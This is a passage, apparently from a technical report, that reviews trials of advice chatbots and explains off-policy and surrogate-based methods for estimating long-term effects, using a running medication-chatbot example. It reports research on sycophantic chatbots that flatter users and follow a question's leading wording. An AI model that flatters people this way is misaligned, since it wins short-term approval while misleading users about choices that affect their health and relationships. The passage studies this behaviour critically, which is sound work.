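*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The longest assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier chats, another's had a profile from a long survey, and the control group's had no personal information.

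| Trial | Immediate measure | Latest measure | Evidence about action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Lower well-being than after a hobby chat | No difference after two to three weeks | Self-reported following |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | More helpful and understanding, according to users of the sycophantic AI | Lower satisfaction with social life over three weeks | Intention to act; self-reported time with others |
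| Cheng and colleagues | Higher ratings for flattering replies | None after the session | Intention to make amends; a letter written in the session |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Usefulness and closeness, rising daily | Attitudes at the end of day five | Intention to act; choices in a short task |

After each session in the three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and they had stronger intentions to act on its advice. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), and their preference for advice from close friends and family over the AI weakened. A developer with only the session ratings would choose the sycophantic version. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three chatbot styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic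 one.

The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where flattery was most likely to matter because users were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants' feelings about their relationships changed, but the study found no drop in the time they spent with other people. About 16% of the people with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions, and the analysis assumes that the recorded data account for who went missing.

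Cheng and colleagues measured intentions rather than later apologies, but they also had participants write a letter to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Writing an apology takes more commitment than rating an intention on a scale, but the letter was still part of the experiment, and participants didn't have to send it. In another experiment, half the participants believed that a human had written the reply. People trusted the same text less when it was labeled as AI, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the text swayed them. Asking people whether they trust advice is therefore a poor way to test whether it has influenced them.

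Intentions partly predict later behavior. In the UK trial, participants who said after the chat that they meant to follow the advice were more likely to report weeks later that they had. But both measures were self-reports, and participants may have wanted to seem consistent. A trial that measures only intentions would also miss the tablet user who means to phone her prescriber but never does.

The DeepMind study's "advice uptake" measure records stated intention rather than behavior: participants rated their agreement with "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today". Agreement rose by 0.08 points a day on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness also rose. Most of these changes were similar in all three groups, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalization. That is plausible, but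 every group used a chatbot, so the study can't isolate the effect of exposure. The topic also changed each day, and the analysis included only people who completed all five sessions, who may have liked the chatbot more than those who left.

On the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to act on the advice than the control group, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. In the UK trial, by contrast, personal information slightly increased reported following. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on day one, only instructions about how to personalize its replies, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the difference. The two trials also measured different outcomes, since this one measured intentions on the day and the UK trial measured reported actions weeks later.

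The same study shows how self-reports can miss a change in behavior. Participants in all three groups rated their conversations as about equally intimate. But when the researchers used a language model to count personal details in the chat logs, the count rose faster in the memory group than in the control group. Over the five days, the memory group averaged 3.34 details and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction.

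The researchers also observed participants' choices in a final task. Participants listed uses for a paperclip, with a promised bonus for each valid one, and could consult an AI that made some impossible suggestions. Neither form of personalization made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. These were real choices, apparently with money at stake, but they are weak evidence about whether someone would take bad advice about a marriage.

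Akbulut and colleagues had planned for 380 people per group. They set the smallest effect worth detecting at 0.30 standard deviations and simulated the study 5,000 times to check that it would have at least 90% power. For a yes-or-no outcome near 75%, an effect of that size is roughly 12 percentage points. A trial this size can detect a fairly large shift in attitudes, but it would usually miss the three-point difference between two sensible answers about tablets.

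### What users take from a medical chatbot

Before users can act on advice, they have to describe their problem well enough to get a good answer and then understand it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in a written medical scenario, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

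| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group. The control group's odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The transcripts show that information got lost in the conversations between participants and models. The models nearly always named a relevant condition when researchers gave them the full scenario, but did so only 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with participants. One reason is that people left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never added more. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage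 in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

More was lost between the chatbot's reply and the user's decision. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so people picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. When a chatbot lists several possibilities, the user still has to choose among them, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis.

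These decisions were about imaginary illnesses, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or might panic. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether their users will do better too. In the NOHARM study, physicians left out many of GPT-5.4's valuable recommendations, which suggests that a stronger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Neither study followed a patient, but both found a large loss before adherence could matter. A benchmark might give the chatbot full marks for asking the tablet user about side effects, even if she never mentions the swollen ankles that would have identified the drug responsible.

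### A six-week trial with positive results

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report benefits from Flourish, a well-being app. Its chatbot talks with users about their mood and suggests small activities, such as doing a breathing exercise or complimenting someone. In a six-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app at least two days a week or not at all.

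By the sixth week, students with the app reported positive emotion 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience grew. Mindfulness held steady among app users but declined in the control group. The researchers found no effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress, which they attribute partly to the students not being a clinical group.

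Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts. The team preregistered its hypotheses and published its data, so outsiders can check the analysis. Attrition was substantial but similar in both groups, with 74% of app users and 70% of the control group answering the last survey.

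The statistical evidence is modest. Six of the eight main outcomes improved significantly, but all six had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None remains significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard adjustment for testing several outcomes at once. Six improvements are stronger evidence than one, but measures like loneliness and belonging overlap, so a single chance difference between the groups could affect several of them.

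It is also unclear how much the students used the app. To protect their privacy, the researchers asked students to copy figures from the app's activity log instead of collecting usage data from the company. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days a week, but the averages it reports for the three two-week periods come to about 2.6.

The larger uncertainty comes from the control group, which got no substitute for the app. Students with the app knew they were receiving something meant to make them happier, and this alone could have raised their scores. In the UK trial, the control group also had a friendly conversation, and the advice brought no lasting advantage. The two results could both be true if much of the benefit comes from regular attention and encouragement, or if Flourish's activities work but a single 20-minute chat is too little to help. A trial could separate these explanations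 by having the control group talk to a chatbot about hobbies, as often and for as long as the other group uses the app.

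## Estimating the effect of new advice from logged conversations

A developer may change the chatbot several times in the three months or more that a trial takes. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well a new policy would do from data collected while a different policy was in use. The developer of the tablet chatbot would use past users' records, including whether each user was still on treatment after three months, to predict the result of a version that no user has seen.

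Suppose the old policy chooses at random, giving the permissive answer 80% of the time and the careful one 20%. The new policy gives them 10% and 90% of the time. On average, a log of 1,000 conversations would look like this:

| Answer | Conversations | Still on treatment | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 800 | 328 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Careful | 200 | 148 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

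Under the old policy, 476 of the 1,000 users are still on treatment, a share of 0.476.

### Reweighting the old conversations

The new policy gives the careful answer 4.5 times as often as the old one, so each careful conversation in the log should count 4.5 times. Each permissive one should count an eighth of a time. These *importance weights* are

*w* = π₁(*a* | *h*) / π₀(*a* | *h*)

where *h* is everything the chatbot had received when it replied, *a* is the reply, and π₀ and π₁ are the old and new policies. Let *y* be 1 for a user who is still on treatment and 0 for one who isn't. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) averages the weighted outcomes over all *n* conversations:

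IPS estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = (328 × 0.125 + 148 × 4.5) / 1,000 = 0.707

The new policy would therefore keep about 71% of users on treatment. But this estimate comes almost entirely from the 200 careful conversations, so it is much noisier than you would expect from a sample of 1,000. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is about 5 percentage points. Testing the new policy directly on 1,000 real users would reduce that to 1.4 points, and a direct test on about 83 users would be as precise as the estimate from the log.

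Some of the noise comes from luck in how often each answer turns up. If the log happened to contain 220 careful answers instead of 200, with the same success rates, the weights would add up to 1,087.5 and the estimate would rise to 0.773. *Self-normalized* IPS corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

Self-normalized estimate = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

This estimator gives 0.710 for the log with 220 careful answers. It has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows, but in this example it reduces the standard error to about 2.8 points.

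Both formulas need the probability that the old policy gave each logged reply. A system can record these probabilities as it runs, which Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call "perfect logging" in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. The old policy must also have had some chance of giving every reply that the new one might give. If the old chatbot never gave the careful answer, the log contains no examples of it to reweight. There must be no hidden confounding, meaning that nothing outside *h* influences both the reply and the outcome. The developer also needs the outcomes of all users, or of a sample chosen independently of how they fared.

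### Predicting the outcomes instead

In the *direct method*, which uses no weights, the developer fits a model *q*(*h*, *a*) that predicts the outcome of each reply, then averages its predictions over the replies that the new policy would give. This works if the predictions are good, but the model's data comes from the old policy. When 80% of the logged answers are permissive, most of the data is about an answer that the new policy rarely gives.

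Suppose the model is too optimistic, predicting that 60% of users stay on treatment after the permissive answer and 80% after the careful one. The direct method then gives 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.78, which is 7 points too high. The *doubly robust* estimator begins with this figure and uses the weights to correct it:

Doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *q*(*h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ))

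The permissive predictions are 19 points too high, which contributes 0.8 × 0.125 × (−0.19) = −0.019. The careful predictions are 6 points too high, which contributes 0.2 × 4.5 × (−0.06) = −0.054. Together, these corrections lower the estimate to 0.707.

As Dudík and colleagues explain, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are accurate. In practice both are often somewhat wrong, but the estimator can still help. If the developer also mistakenly thinks that the old policy gave the careful answer 25% of the time, when the true rate was 20%, IPS gives 0.577, the direct method still gives 0.78, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.717. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that the new policy must not depend on the data used to evaluate it, a condition that is easy to break. A developer who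 tries fifty prompts on one log and reports the best estimate will overstate the gain.

Even perfect predictions would not remove all the noise. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024) derive the variance in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, and one term does not depend on the predictions. It is the average of *w*² times the variance of outcomes among similar users who got the same reply. In the tablet log, this term alone produces a standard error of 2.8 points.

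When the user's state changes over time, the developer can fit a transition model, like the monthly one for treatment, and use it to simulate the new policy. This *model-based* estimation avoids large weights, but its errors can build up. Suppose the true monthly probability of stopping treatment is 0.10 but the model estimates 0.12, and that both in reality and in the model, 5% of the users who are off treatment restart each month. The predicted share on treatment is then 2 percentage points too low after one month, 4.5 after three and about 6 after twelve.

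### Long conversations

So far each user has received one reply. In a longer conversation, the weight is the product of the weights for each turn. If the chatbot gives a permissive or careful reply at each turn, with the same probabilities as before, a conversation with five careful replies gets a weight of 4.5⁵, or about 1,845.

| Turns | Weight if all replies are careful | Share of the log with only careful replies | Effective size of a log of 100,000 |
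|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 20% | 24,600 |
| 2 | 20 | 4% | 6,060 |
| 3 | 91 | 0.8% | 1,490 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 0.03% | 90 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 0.00001% | less than 1 |

The effective size is roughly the number of equally weighted conversations that would carry as much information as the weighted log. With five turns, 59% of conversations under the new policy would contain only careful replies, but only one in 3,125 logged conversations does. A log of 1,000 conversations probably contains no such conversation. The estimate will therefore be far too low in most logs of that size and far too high in the few that contain one.

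*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. It avoids multiplying weights over time by comparing how often each policy visits each state. For advice, the relevant states include the user's intentions and habits, which the chatbot can't observe. A simpler method weights each reward only by the replies that came before it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this doesn't always reduce the variance over a finite horizon. This method doesn't help in the tablet case, where the only outcome comes after the last reply.

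### Replies that never recur

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it will almost never write the same long reply twice. A developer with access to both the old and new models can calculate the probability of a logged reply under each, but the weight (the new model's probability divided by the old model's) is a product over all the reply's tokens. If the new model makes each token of a 200-token reply just 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000.

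The tablet example avoids this by sorting every reply into one of two categories. That only works if the new model's careful answers have the same effect as the old model's. If the new model's careful answers are too long for most users to finish, the logged success rate of 74% no longer applies. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) describes a more refined approach for experiments, in which a language model generates the texts and the analysis uses the model's internal representation of each text to adjust for features other than the one being studied. This could help estimate the effect of one feature, such as a suggestion to call the prescriber, when texts with that feature also tend to be longer or warmer.

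### Outcomes outside the product

A chatbot's log ends when the user closes the chat, so the developer needs surveys or pharmacy records to find out who is still on treatment. Relying instead on users who come back and mention their tablets can badly distort the estimate. Suppose half of those still on treatment report back, but only a fifth of those who have stopped do. The success rates then appear to be 63% for the permissive answer and 88% for the careful one, and the estimate for the new policy rises from 0.707 to 0.853.

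Some health programs record the outcome automatically. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes electronic pill bottles that logged each opening. For half, an algorithm chose a daily text message based partly on how well the patient had been taking the medication. Over six months, average adherence was 74.3% with messages and 67.7% without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gain was 13.6 percentage points, with an interval of 1.7 to 27.1. The size of the effect is uncertain because the trial was small and the adjustment roughly doubled the raw difference.

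This setting suits off-policy evaluation much better than open-ended advice does. Each patient received about 28 distinct messages over the six months, so the messages recurred, and the bottles recorded adherence on the same day and the next. Adherence was 90.7% on days when the message reported the patient's recent record, compared with about 76% for most other types of message. But the algorithm chose messages partly based on past adherence, so some of that gap may reflect which patients got which messages rather than the effect of the messages.

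### Users who ask for the answer they want

The wording of a question can also be a confounder. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, describes people who ask whether a particular drug will work for their condition rather than which drug would be best. Such questions can prompt a sycophantic answer.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how the wording of a question changes the answers of eight language models. They gave each model the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about a treatment in positive and negative terms, such as whether it is safe and whether it is dangerous. The two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time. When they asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement was ordinary randomness and about four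 points came from the wording. The effect was larger in conversations where the user kept pressing. The questions came from templates, and real users may press harder or more subtly.

In the tablet case, suppose half the users have already decided to stop taking the tablets, and they ask, "It's fine to pause these, right?" The old chatbot gives them the permissive answer 95% of the time. The undecided half ask more neutrally and get that answer 65% of the time, so the overall rate is still 80%.

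| User | Answer | Users per 1,000 | Still on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved to stop | Permissive | 475 | 21% |
| Resolved to stop | Careful | 25 | 54% |
| Undecided | Permissive | 325 | 61% |
| Undecided | Careful | 175 | 94% |

The careful answer raises the success rate by 33 points in each group, and the log as a whole still has 476 users on treatment. But most users who got the careful answer were undecided, so their success rate is 89%, compared with 37% after the permissive answer, and the gap appears to be 52 points. A developer who uses the overall weights of 0.125 and 4.5 estimates the new policy's success rate at 0.838, but the true value is 0.707.

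The log contains enough information to fix this, because it records the words the chatbot responded to. For users who asked the leading question, the correct weights are 0.10/0.95 = 0.105 and 0.90/0.05 = 18. For the others they are 0.154 and 2.57. With these weights the estimate returns to 0.707, although it now depends heavily on the 25 users who had resolved to stop and got the careful answer. The developer only needs to know how likely each reply was given the exact text the chatbot received, not which users had resolved to stop.

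That repair fails if something outside the log affects the reply. The chatbot may have used a stored memory that the log omits, or the user may have regenerated the answer until she got one she liked. Users also choose which model to ask. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a reader who prefers concise summaries, picks a model known for them and then rates it highly. Comparing raw ratings would mistake the effect of the reader's taste for the effect of the model.

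### Testing how much hidden confounding would matter

When a developer suspects a hidden cause but can't measure it, *sensitivity analysis* shows how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) sets the strength with a number Γ (gamma), which is at least 1. The odds of a reply are its probability divided by the probability of not getting it. If the hidden cause is *u*, the assumption is

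1/Γ ≤ (odds of the reply given *h* and *u*) / (odds of the reply given *h*) ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and Γ = 2 means that the hidden cause can at most double or halve the odds. For each Γ, the developer calculates the lowest and highest values of the new policy that fit the log.

Imagine that the log in the last example had lost the wording of the questions. Ignoring sampling error, the results would be:

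| Γ | Possible share on treatment under the new policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 76% to 88% |
| 5 | 52% to 91% |

The lower limit stays above the old policy's 47.6% until Γ reaches about 5.5. In this example, the odds of the permissive answer are 19 to 1 for users resolved to stop and 4 to 1 overall, a ratio of 4.75, which is below 5.5. The developer could therefore correctly conclude that the new policy is better, but would have little idea by how much.

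A real developer wouldn't know the figure of 4.75 and would have to choose Γ by judgment or from other evidence. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calibrates its own version of this parameter against a study with randomized eligibility, using the smallest value that gives a lower limit no higher than the one from the randomized data. If a small trial of the new tablet policy gave a lower limit of 65% for the share, for example, Γ would have to be at least 3.3.

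The problem gets much worse over several turns. With Γ = 2, the correct weight can be up to 1.8 times the calculated one for one careful reply, and up to 19 times for five. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show that even slight confounding at every decision can heavily bias an estimate. They get useful limits by assuming that confounding affects only one decision. In their sepsis example, a doctor may decide on the first antibiotic using facts missing from the record, and the team then follows standard protocols. That assumption is harder to defend for a chat in which the user keeps arguing for the answer she wants.

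### Randomizing on purpose

The developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by adding some randomness to the live system and recording the probabilities. In a *micro-randomized trial*, the system randomly picks an option for the same person at each decision. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) did this in a psychotherapy class. After each practice session, the system picked one of four review activities for the student, each with a probability of 25% regardless of what had happened before. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomly picked one of five methods for producing a participant's motivational message each day.

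With four equally likely options, each single-step weight is at most 4, and the user's traits can't affect which option she gets. But these trials mainly measure effects soon after each decision. Measuring treatment after three months still requires a trial that randomizes users among answers that all seem safe.

Jin and Syrgkanis use a small experiment to learn how outcomes depend on the question and the text of the reply. They then have each candidate model answer the stored questions and use the learned relationship to predict the outcomes of its replies. They use the large confounded log only to reduce noise. They tested six ways of doing this on summarization and coding tasks, and none was consistently best. The method also assumes a single reply. In a longer chat, a different first answer would have led the user to write a different second message, which the stored conversations don't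 contain.

Randomly assigning chatbots to users doesn't randomize their conversations, because users also shape them. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are each assigned a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist makes the conversation civil, while the troll trades insults with the chatbot. An intention-to-treat comparison, between users assigned the civil chatbot and users assigned the uncivil one, is still valid. But comparing conversations that turned out civil with those that turned out uncivil would partly compare therapists with trolls.

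### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied these estimators to a real advice system. Seven students uploaded data from their wearables and discussed it with a language model that could search the web, run code and send email reminders. The students rated 280 of the model's 350 replies from one to five stars.

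The researchers avoided the problem of free text by evaluating only the choices of whether to use a tool and whether to answer briefly or in detail. They hadn't recorded the probabilities of these choices, so they estimated the probabilities from the log and capped the weights at 50. They used self-normalized weighting for tool success and engagement, and a doubly robust estimator for ratings, with a correction for missing ratings.

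Always using a tool averaged 0.304 on the combined reward, and never using one averaged 0.044. But constant tool use had opposite effects on two groups of users. Those with high health literacy and low confidence in their own abilities did better on both satisfaction and the other measures. Those with low health literacy and high confidence did worse on both, and their estimated satisfaction fell by 1.4 standard deviations. A developer who looked only at the average would have released a policy that made the coach worse for this second group.

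Seven people split into four subgroups are too few to establish which kinds of user benefit from tools. The average gain is also uncertain, because the interval for the score of constant tool use (0.001 to 0.524) overlaps the one for no tool use (−0.045 to 0.198). The gain also depends on how the researchers weighted the parts of the reward for users with different levels of literacy. Without those weights, constant tool use scored slightly lower than no tool use both on satisfaction and on the other measures. Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and don't claim to estimate long-term value. None of their rewards measures whether a student later slept better or exercised more.

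### Methods from 2026 for text and long interactions

Three recent methods are designed to avoid importance weights on whole texts. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents ADWM, a model-based method for AI agents that take many steps. ADWM learns from logs how an environment, such as a shopping website, responds to an agent's actions. The new agent then acts inside this model. After each action, a diffusion process generates a numerical representation of what the agent would see next by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, partly guided by the new agent's action probabilities. Another part of the model predicts the reward, and the estimate is the average over many runs.

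The researchers tested ADWM on four benchmarks in which agents answer questions, do science tasks, carry out household chores in a text world or shop online. The old and new agents differed so much that the importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. ADWM's rankings of the policies had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings, compared with 0.48 for the best classical method. Most of these rankings compared only five versions of one agent, made by replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. Such versions are easier to tell apart than two sensible ways of giving advice. A good ranking also doesn't mean the estimated values are accurate.

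OTROPE, which Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, propose, is closer to the doubly robust estimator. It needs a modest number of replies from the old model with human ratings, and a larger number from the new model without them. Language models act as judges and predict a rating for every reply. The method converts each question and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then uses *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another, to choose weights that make the old replies resemble the new ones. The estimate is

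average judge score of the new replies + Σ *w*ᵢ × (human rating − judge score) over the old replies

The weights add up to 1, and the method doesn't need the probability of any text. It assumes that the old replies cover the same regions of meaning as the new ones, and that the judges make similar errors on nearby texts. The second assumption could fail for medical advice, for example with "You can stop your tablets" and "You can't stop your tablets". Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that two texts that differ only in a negation may lie close together and still have very different consequences.

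In tests on two human preference datasets, OTROPE estimated how often people would prefer the new model's replies to those of other models. With GPT-4 as the new model and a weighted combination of judges, its average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimator. The method covers only single replies so far. The preferences are also immediate feedback, so the permissive answer could still score higher even if they were estimated more accurately.

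Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, use a log to build a better policy rather than only to evaluate one. Their method, PolicyLift, learns to sort replies into a few categories that predict the outcome and occur across many kinds of question. It then learns which category works best in each situation, among those the old system used often enough. To produce a reply, it samples from the old system until it gets one in the chosen category.

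For the tablet question, that might mean rejecting permissive answers until a careful one appears, which would take five attempts on average. Every careful answer comes from the old system, so if the log is unconfounded and the categories are right, the new policy keeps 74% of users on treatment. The guarantee depends on using only the old system's answers, which also means that PolicyLift can't produce a better kind of answer. It doesn't correct for hidden confounding, and in the earlier example its estimate would be 89%. Schweisthal and colleagues tested it on synthetic data, on generated news headlines with an artificial reward, and on personalized texts about films. For the film texts, it raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236, but that reward came from a simulator trained on real users' responses.

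No one has yet tested any of these three methods on people's real later outcomes. Saito and colleagues did run such a test on an estimator that adds early signals. They used A/B test data from a music streaming platform, where the company could observe later listening without following anyone outside the product.

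## Predicting late outcomes from early signals

A developer who must wait three months to learn whether users are still on treatment can test about four versions of the chatbot a year. A *surrogate* is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome like this one. One possible surrogate is the user's answer when the chatbot asks, at the end of the chat, whether she intends to continue treatment.

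### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two incomplete datasets. A short experiment records which answer each user got and what the user said afterward (the early measurements), but ends before the late outcome. Older data contains the early measurements and the late outcome, but not the answers being compared. The developer learns from the older data how to predict the late outcome from the early measurements, and this prediction is called the *surrogate index*. The developer then calculates the index for every user in the experiment and compares the averages for the two answers.

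Suppose that in a clinic's old records, 80% of patients who said they would continue treatment were still on it three months later, along with 20% of the rest. In the new experiment, 70% of users say they will continue after the permissive answer and 80% after the careful one. The index predicts:

- permissive: 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 62%
- careful: 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 20% = 68%

To see when this works, let *a* be the answer, *m* the early measurement and *y* the late outcome. The average outcome after answer *a* in the experiment is

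E[*y* | *a*, new] = Σ P(*m* | *a*, new) · E[*y* | *a*, *m*, new], summed over the values of *m*

The experiment supplies the first factor but not the second. Replacing the second with E[*y* | *m*, old], which the old records supply, takes two assumptions:

- The *surrogacy assumption* is that the answer affects the late outcome only through the measured surrogates. Among users who say they will continue, it then makes no difference which answer they read, and *a* drops out of the second factor.
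- *Comparability* is the assumption that the same early measurement predicts the same late outcome in both datasets, so "old" can replace "new".

Comparing the two averages also requires that, in the experiment, nothing influences both which answer a user receives and the outcome. Randomly assigning the answers ensures this. If traits that matter, such as age, are recorded, all three conditions need to hold only among users with the same traits.

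Comparability can fail even when surrogacy holds. If the clinic's nurses phoned patients who missed a refill but the chatbot's users don't get these calls, perhaps only 65% of the users who say they will continue actually do. The careful answer's advantage would then be 4.5 points instead of the predicted 6. The error wouldn't be detectable in either dataset, because the experiment has no late outcomes and the clinic's records don't include the answers. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications in this kind of data.

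The method could be tested on a job-training program in California because researchers had followed its participants for nine years. The test left out the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and the record of who got the training at three others. The aim was to estimate Riverside's long-term effect from the remaining data. An index based on six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments gave a close estimate. For average employment rates, the standard error was also 35% smaller than with the real long-term outcomes, because the index leaves out variation that the early measurements don't predict. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with customers' revenue. After the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. But choosing customers' treatments using only their revenue from the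 first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies of the same kind of program, so that researchers don't have to simply assume surrogacy for a new intervention. No such library exists for AI advice.

### How the index fails in the tablet case

After three months, 41% of users who got the permissive answer are actually on treatment, compared with 74% of those who got the careful one. The real gap is 33 points, but the index predicts 6. The question about intentions doesn't capture one effect of the permissive answer. Some users sincerely say they will continue, but when the packet runs out, they remember the chatbot's reassurance and don't order a refill. The careful answer also has a larger effect than the index predicts, because some users see their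 prescriber and switch to a drug they can tolerate.

| Said she would continue | Old records | After the permissive answer | After the careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 50% | 85% |
| No | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Under surrogacy, the last two columns would be the same. Better historical data wouldn't make them match. Even if the developer waited for the outcomes of everyone in the experiment and fitted the index to both groups together, the index would predict a gap of only 4.5 points.

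The wrong estimate would also look precise. With 1,000 users per answer, the 95% interval around the predicted gap runs from about 3.7 to 8.3 points, even if the old records are perfectly accurate. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, found the same combination of error and apparent precision in data from an HIV trial with 2,139 participants. They estimated the effect of newer drug regimens on immune cell counts after 96 weeks, using the count at week 20 as the surrogate. Assuming surrogacy cut the standard error from 9.2 to 3.9 cells per cubic millimeter but also halved the estimated effect. The week-20 count helped predict the week-96 count but didn't capture the drugs' full effect on it.

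Liu and colleagues suggest combining the two estimates. Their method starts from an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy and gives weight to the surrogate-based one only if the gain in precision seems to outweigh the likely bias. It needs late outcomes for some of the trial's participants, so the tablet developer would have to follow at least a sample for three months. In simulations with 1,000 people, the method's confidence intervals were too narrow when the surrogacy assumption was moderately wrong, because the bias was large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably.

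In the tablet example, the index at least picks the better answer, but it can also pick the worse one. Suppose the permissive answer is so reassuring that 85% of users say they will continue after a short break. The index then predicts 71% for the permissive answer, 3 points more than for the careful one, but the true share is still 41%. This is the *surrogate paradox*, in which an intervention improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes along with better outcomes, yet the intervention makes the outcome worse. A milder version of the problem arose in medicine when US regulators gave the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two late-stage trials had conflicting results on patients' symptoms.

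A surrogate can mislead even if the AI's answer has no effect on the outcome except through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen when the surrogate and the outcome share a hidden cause. For example, motivation may lead patients both to say they will continue and to do so. If a chatbot persuades ten more patients in every hundred to say yes without making them more motivated, the index rises by 6 points, but no more patients continue. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) both propose indices that allow for such hidden causes but rely on other assumptions.

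### Adding back what the surrogate misses

Saito and colleagues split the expected late outcome into two parts:

*q*(*h*, *a*, *m*) = *g*(*h*, *m*) + *d*(*h*, *a*, *m*)

As before, *h* is everything the chatbot had received when it replied. The *surrogate effect* *g* is the part that the early signals explain. The *action effect* *d* is the difference that the reply makes among users with the same early signals, and the surrogate index assumes that it is zero. Their method, Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation (LOPE), estimates a new policy's value from logged data as

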